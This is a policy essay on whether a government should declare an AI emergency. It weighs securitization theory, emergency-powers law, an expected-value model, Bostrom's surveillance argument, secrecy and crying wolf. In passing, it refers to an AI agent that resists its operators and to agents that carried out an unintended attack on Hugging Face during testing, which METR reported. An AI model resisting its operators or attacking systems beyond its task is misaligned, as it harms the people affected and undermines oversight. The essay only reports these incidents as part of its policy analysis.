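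Someone who declares an existential threat usually has some authority to speak for a state. The speaker claims that something people value, such as their country, will not survive unless the government acts at once, and asks for powers, money or secrecy that would be refused in ordinary politics. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker gets what he asked for. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), compares calling something a security problem to making a promise or a bet, because saying the words is itself the act. He argues that even a real danger becomes a security issue only when someone chooses to treat it as one.

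In these terms, Sanders has completed only half of a securitization. He has called AI a threat to the species, but Congress has not accepted any exceptional measure against it. A president would be better placed, because he can declare an emergency without persuading anyone first. He would have to persuade the courts later if companies sued him, or Congress if he asked it for money.

### Why the theory's founders preferred normal politics

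Wæver developed his ideas by studying Europe during the Cold War. Communist governments treated trade, travel and talk of human rights as threats to their survival, which gave them a pretext to suppress all three. Western politicians who favoured détente tried to reassure those governments so that the two sides could negotiate over these subjects. Wæver summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!" In the 1998 book, he and his co-authors called a return to normal politics the best "long-range option" (quoted in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, 2011).

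He had particular doubts about calling environmental damage a security problem. People who think in terms of security assume an enemy who means harm, look to the state for defence and tend to search for the danger abroad. This does not suit pollution, which people mostly cause by accident and at home. It suits AI in part. An agent that resists its operators is somewhat like an enemy, so the language of defence fits it better than it fits a warming climate. But nobody at OpenAI intended the attack on Hugging Face, and the remedy for careless engineering looks more like product safety than war.

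Other scholars think securitization is sometimes right. Under the political theorist Rita Floyd's Just Securitization Theory, a government may securitize a threat if it expects this to be the best option available. According to *When is securitization morally required*, a government has a duty to do so only after plausible, less harmful alternatives have failed. By these standards, a declaration about superintelligence might be permissible, but it can hardly be a duty yet, because Congress has not tried licensing, compulsory testing or a shutdown law.

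### Why states struggle to treat a danger to everyone as their own

The political scientist Nathan Sears wanted to extend the idea of security from countries to the whole species. In *Existential security* (2020), he argued that human-made threats that could end civilisation, such as nuclear war, deserve their own security policy. He then tried to explain why the great powers keep failing to adopt one, a pattern he called "macrosecuritisation failure". He presented the finished theory at a conference in Montréal on the day he died in 2023, according to Global Policy's *Two meetings*. In his account, the main obstacle is rivalry. Each power fears the others more than it fears the shared danger, so it treats a technology that threatens everybody as one it must have first.

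The first attempt to control nuclear weapons followed this pattern. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control all dangerous atomic work, and its delegate, Bernard Baruch, told the United Nations that the choice was between life and death. The Americans wanted inspections in place before they gave up their bombs, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It tested its own in 1949. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) conclude in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that no attempt to securitize either nuclear weapons or climate change on behalf of humanity has succeeded so far.

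Yet states have dealt with at least one global danger through ordinary diplomacy. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which was easier because manufacturers could sell substitutes. This suggests that how much states have to give up matters more than how frightening the danger sounds. That is discouraging for efforts to limit AI, because the leading countries expect so much from it.

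*Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) concludes from the nuclear case that a policy for human survival will succeed only if states see it as part of their own national security. That supports ControlAI's decision to ask Britain to recognise AI as a threat rather than appeal to humanity in general. But this approach carries a risk, because a minister who accepts that AI is a matter of national security may conclude that Britain needs more AI.

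In *Existential security*, a reply to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask who gets to speak for humanity and worry that a powerful state could present its own interests as everyone's. An American president who declared an emergency on humanity's behalf would also represent the country with the most to gain from leading in AI.

### Speed when the legislature is slow

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, and models improve within months. If a dangerous system appears before Congress passes one, a president with emergency powers may be the only official able to act. Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos, law professors at Berkeley, argue more broadly that democracies may sometimes use emergency powers outside national security, and even to bring about lasting reform.

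Chachko and Linos argue in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* that gridlock has left governments badly equipped for economic, health, climate and energy crises, so leaders will use emergency powers anyway. They want courts to judge such measures by a stricter test, which would require a severe crisis, a clear procedure and a time limit. Instead of having to be necessary and proportionate, as is usual, a measure would need broad agreement across parties and institutions, and it could not disproportionately burden vulnerable groups, even indirectly. Of their three American examples, President George W. Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes this test, while President Biden's student loan relief and President Trump's border wall fail it.

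Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, reply that fear produces "a mirage of consensus", because critics keep quiet in a crisis and voters accept things they would otherwise resist. A lasting reform outlives that agreement. They also dispute the car industry example. Congress had set aside the money for financial institutions, and a separate rescue bill for car makers had failed in the Senate, so Bush acted with the opposition's leaders and against many in his own party. They call the whole proposal an argument for a "benevolent dictator".

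That label is unfair, since Chachko and Linos would give the judgement to courts and keep every existing legal limit. The critics have a better case on the car rescue, although most senators who voted supported the bill, which failed because it fell short of the 60 votes it needed. The example shows how hard it is to tell whether Congress is gridlocked or has refused to act.

An AI halt would fail Chachko and Linos's test today because the test requires agreement among leaders and institutions. Polls find agreement among voters, but the parties' leaders do not agree on a halt. American emergency law also gives a president no power to stop training, and Chachko and Linos's framework would not supply it because it leaves the president's legal authority unchanged.

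Congress can move quickly when its members are convinced. In 2008 it passed a $700 billion bank rescue two weeks after the Treasury asked for it, despite rejecting a first version. The Sanders bill has stalled because most members don't support it, and an emergency declaration would avoid that disagreement without resolving it. Deeks and Eichensehr, in *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies*, argue that debate and disagreement within government can also improve policy and protect rights. With a few more days of argument, the Commerce Department might have realized that its June export controls would take two Anthropic models offline even for Americans.

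The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* recommends repealing emergency powers for any situation in which Congress can act fast enough itself. By that test, officials should have an existing power to use against an AI agent spreading through hospital networks, because they would have only hours to respond. A large training run takes months and requires a data centre that takes even longer to build, so Congress has time to vote.

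### A signal to agencies and allies

Even a declaration with few legal effects could show officials what to work on first. Buzan, quoted by Wæver, accepts that the security label is useful for "signalling danger and setting priority". A president who declared an AI emergency against the wishes of a rich industry would also be taking a political risk, which might lead other governments to believe him.

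It is uncertain how far other governments would follow an American declaration. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and finds that all three describe AI as a security threat in similar terms but adopt different policies. Each government responds through its own agencies and habits. An American declaration might therefore lead the EU to tighten its rules and China to spend more on chips.

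Within one country, the signal works best when agencies have money and a task, as the health emergencies showed. Most of the tasks don't depend on a declaration. George Franco, a retired American special forces officer, lists many in *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He wants critical companies to keep three backups for essential communications, as the army does, and to practise running equipment by hand. The owner of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast, may not have planned properly for a manual restart before hackers attacked it in 2021. Franco also wants towns to hold more food, fuel and medicine, because an AI-assisted attack could hit many regions at once and leave them unable to help each other.

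Agencies could start much of this work under ordinary budgets. A declaration might get them to start sooner, if it stood out among the emergencies already in force.

### Better safe than sorry, in numbers

In a passage that the Cato Institute quotes, Sanders conceded to the Senate that AI might turn out well without new safeguards, but said he would rather be safe than sorry. This is a serious argument, because a government can lift an unnecessary halt but nobody can reverse an extinction. A small chance of extinction may therefore justify large sacrifices to avoid it.

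The argument depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody declares an emergency, *L* the size of the loss, *s* the share of the risk that a declaration would remove and *c* the cost of declaring. The declaration is worthwhile if

*p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *c*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, the loss would be 10,000 units and a declaration costs 5 units. If the declaration removes 2 percent of the risk, it prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 10 units, for a net gain of 5. If it removes only 0.5 percent, it prevents 2.5 units, and the country is worse off by 2.5. The declaration breaks even if it removes 1 percent of the risk.

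Because *p* and *s* are multiplied, doubling one has the same effect as doubling the other. Public debate is nearly all about *p*. Hinton, Christiano and Hubinger have each published an estimate of something like it, but none has estimated *s*, the share of the danger a declaration would remove. That share could range from zero, for a speech that would prevent nothing even if *p* were 50 percent, to a large fraction, for a lawful worldwide halt that countries could verify.

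The right value of *s* is also smaller than it may seem, because it should count only the risk that a declaration would remove beyond what ordinary law would. A good shutdown law may provide most of the benefit without a declaration.

Some measures could make a catastrophe more likely. A halt might push research into secret programmes or into countries with weaker safeguards, and the fear of one might lead companies to hide incidents. Call the share of risk that a declaration adds *h*. The net gain is then

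*p* × (*s* − *h*) × *L* − *c*.

| Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Share removed (*s*) | Share added (*h*) | Expected loss prevented | Net gain after a cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 5% | 2% | 1.5% | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 5% | 2% | 3% | −5 | −10 |
| 10% | 2% | 3% | −10 | −15 |

All the figures in the table are invented, and the loss is fixed at 10,000 units. The last two rows show that when a declaration adds more risk than it removes, a higher chance of catastrophe weakens the case for declaring. People who are very frightened of AI therefore have the most reason to ask what the president would do with the powers.

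Assuming an enormous loss does not settle the matter either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that, counting everyone who might ever live, even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives. With a loss that large, the cost *c* hardly matters. The answer then depends on whether *s* is bigger than *h*, and nobody has measured either.

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, warn against relying on such calculations when the probabilities are low and very uncertain, because putting numbers on guesses can create false confidence. Their warning applies to the calculation above, which can only identify the questions that matter. They also want researchers to count "response risks", the dangers created by the response itself, as climate scientists already do.

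### Could a declaration help states reach an agreement?

If two rivals both believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, each has a reason to stop as long as the other does. A formal declaration might persuade Beijing that Washington believes it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an American lobbying group, came close to this argument in June 2025 testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives. He wanted the United States to win the race with China for commercial and military advantage, but said the race towards superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived". He suggested narrow talks with China on superintelligence and perhaps a treaty, if inspectors could verify it.

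Fear has helped rivals to agree before. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and within a year they had set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But both had lived through that crisis, and a declaration by one side would not give the other the same experience. In the détente that Wæver studied, Western politicians instead tried to make communist governments feel less threatened.

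Governments have also given up dangerous technologies without an emergency. Cremer and Kemp point to the 1976 convention against hostile weather modification, agreed after the United States had tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. The convention seems to have discouraged further research, but changing the weather had been of limited military use, so its members gave up little.

A president does not need an emergency declaration to negotiate. A declaration would help mainly if he also restrained American companies, because China would have little reason to trust a warning from a country that was still racing. Beall's programme shows the difficulty, because he recommended "deregulation and acceleration" in the commercial race along with a possible treaty. Chinese officials might not distinguish the commercial race from the one a treaty would limit, since companies use many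 of the same chips, staff and methods for both.

### Bostrom's case for a much stronger state

Bostrom's essay on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019) goes well beyond a temporary declaration. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He imagines, for example, that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from household materials. Out of billions of people, a few would use it, and police who act only after a crime would be too late.

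He argues that survival in such a world would require policing good enough to stop almost anyone from preparing an attack, and global government strong enough to stop any state from going its own way. No society has either capacity today. As an illustration, he describes everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which AI systems would monitor for signs of danger. He doesn't claim that the urn contains a black ball, and he acknowledges that a bad government could abuse such a system.

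Hobson and Corry think the essay shows where uncritical security thinking leads. Cremer and Kemp add that readers should not treat it as a harmless thought experiment, because Bostrom published it in a policy journal and promoted it in a popular talk. Their worry is reasonable, since a government that could watch everyone could also make itself impossible to remove, and many people would count a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe in itself.

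His conclusion does follow if a black ball exists and anyone can use it cheaply. For AI, much therefore depends on how much it costs to build a dangerous system. Training a frontier model currently takes huge quantities of specialised chips and electricity, so inspectors could watch a modest number of sites and leave everyone else alone. If people could one day train such a model on a home computer, watching those sites would no longer be enough. A declaration doesn't fit the problem in either case, because the monitoring would have to continue for as long as the technology existed.

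### The person who declares also chooses the measures

A campaigner who asks for a declaration is asking one official to exercise judgement. Wæver thought this discretion was a problem built into security politics. The state and its elites decide what counts as a threat, so they "can always try to use the instrument of securitization" to gain control of an issue. Goitein observes that leaders who want to rule by decree may find it irresistible to exploit or invent a crisis.

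A president who feared that China would get ahead in AI could declare an AI emergency and use it to clear land for data centres and prioritise chip orders for AI companies. Trump's energy emergency was already intended partly to speed up AI development. Sanders's speech would help the president politically, because he could quote a prominent opponent who agreed that AI was an emergency.

Supporters can answer that a president who wants to speed up AI does not need their help, and that a more cautious one may take office in 2029. The first point is true, but the same problem would return under the president after that. A law that authorises only specific restrictions protects much better than a declaration whose purpose each president can choose. Sanders evidently prefers such a law too, since he asked Congress to act.

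### Powers that stay and spread

Luke Kemp, who studies global catastrophes at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), has warned about what he calls the "stomp reflex", governments' tendency to tighten control in response to a crisis. CSER's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021) describes the concern during the pandemic that officials could abuse emergency powers and that strict rules made for extraordinary circumstances could soon become normal. Kemp gives this warning even though he takes extinction risks seriously.

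Justice Robert Jackson feared that having emergency powers would also lead governments to declare more emergencies. In the steel seizure case of 1952 he wrote that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) applies the line to Trump's growing use of these powers. American emergencies have tended to last a long time, and many democracies elsewhere have declined during emergencies. This gives the worry some support, though the cross-country studies can't show that declaring an emergency caused the decline.

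AI could make the concentration of power worse. If the president halted private training but let the Pentagon continue, the most capable models would end up with the most secretive and heavily armed part of government. Even a halt that applied to everyone would favour whichever company was ahead when it began.

Congress could deal with much of this by making emergencies end unless it approved them. According to Schmidt's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, the ARTICLE ONE Act would have required that approval after 30 days, and it passed House and Senate committees in 2024 with only one vote against. He reports that nobody had reintroduced it in the following Congress. A short limit would suit an attack by AI agents, which officials should be able to contain within weeks. An emergency declared over superintelligence would need a new vote each time it was about to expire, which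 is awkward for supporters of a lasting ban but reasonable for such an important measure.

### Secrecy and rivalry

When officials treat a subject as a security matter, they gain grounds for hiding information about it. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* points out that the public may then be unable to demand a return to normal politics, because people don't know what they would be objecting to. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that most people can compare an official's warning about AI with their own experience, because they have used a chatbot. If a state moves advanced AI into a classified programme, people outside the programme can't make that comparison, and the state's claims become harder to challenge.

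Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing how a company guards its model weights or exactly how a new hacking technique works would help thieves and hackers. But independent researchers find dangerous behaviour partly by testing models they can access, and METR could report on the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI let it see what the agents had done. If the government had classified the incident, other developers might not have learned to check their own tests, as Anthropic did.

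Calling AI a national threat can also intensify the race that makes it dangerous. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests that a growing belief in an AI arms race could itself be a risk, because it could make conflict more likely and divert money and attention from other dangers. The evidence is mostly analogy with the Cold War, and the United States and China would compete over AI whatever anyone called it. Still, blaming a foreign enemy would distract from a danger that has so far appeared largely in American companies' own tests.

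The choice of words may reduce the problem. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* analyses 25 statements by government agencies, technical organisations and media outlets, and finds two kinds of language. Some statements describe threats from particular adversaries to justify extraordinary measures, while others describe risks and recommend prevention through ordinary regulation. A declaration almost has to use the first kind, at least under IEEPA, which requires a foreign threat. Britain's National Risk Register uses the second.

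### Crying wolf, and the benefits a halt would delay

In its response to Sanders's speech, the Cato Institute argued that declaring an emergency now could be a "boy who cried wolf" moment if a real emergency, such as a widespread cyberattack, came later. It listed earlier alarms that came to little, including the Y2K computer bug and the 2019 fear that OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release.

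Neither example supports Cato's argument as well as it seems to. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars fixing the Y2K bug, so the warnings were partly why little went wrong. Countries that had done much less also had few failures, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for about nine months and then released it. This was a small, easily reversed precaution by one company, and it didn't stop people from taking later warnings seriously. Research on weather alerts also suggests that repeated false alarms do more damage than a single one. The objection is much stronger against a president who renews an AI emergency every year while nothing visible happens.

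Cato's other objection is that people would lose benefits of AI. It credits AI with helping in natural disasters, spotting hazards at work and identifying cooling towers that probably contain the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. It fears that requiring innovators to get permission would rule out the best possible futures along with the worst. Such losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people affected, such as patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived a year earlier.

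All the benefits Cato lists come from existing systems, which would keep running during a halt on training larger models. The halt would hold back later improvements, and the loss would grow the longer it lasted. A six-month halt might delay a treatment slightly, but the permanent ban that Sanders wants could prevent it altogether. Cato's objection is therefore strongest against the ban, which doesn't depend on a declaration. It also applies to emergency shutdowns of models in daily use, which would take away benefits immediately.

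Cato wants a discussion now about how to respond to a real AI emergency and how to limit the government's power in one. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act could join that discussion, since they also want lawmakers to settle the rules before a disaster.

### What happens to present harms

Declaring an emergency puts one problem ahead of others. Critics fear that if governments concentrated on extinction, they would pay less attention to biased decisions, fraud and lost jobs. Cremer and Kemp make the same complaint about research on existential risk. They argue that the field's dominant school gives low priority to any catastrophe humanity would survive, even though scientists can't tell in advance which catastrophes those are.

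Experiments found no consistent sign of this among the public, but government agencies may still have to choose. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They may have had other motives, such as pleasing the new American administration, which disliked both subjects. But the change shows that a security label can quickly narrow an institution's work, even without an emergency.

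Requiring developers to report incidents, let outsiders test their models and keep a working way to switch them off would help regulators address discrimination and fraud as well as loss of control. A ban on superintelligence would do less for people whom today's models already harm, and a halt on new training would do almost nothing for them, because the old models would stay in use.
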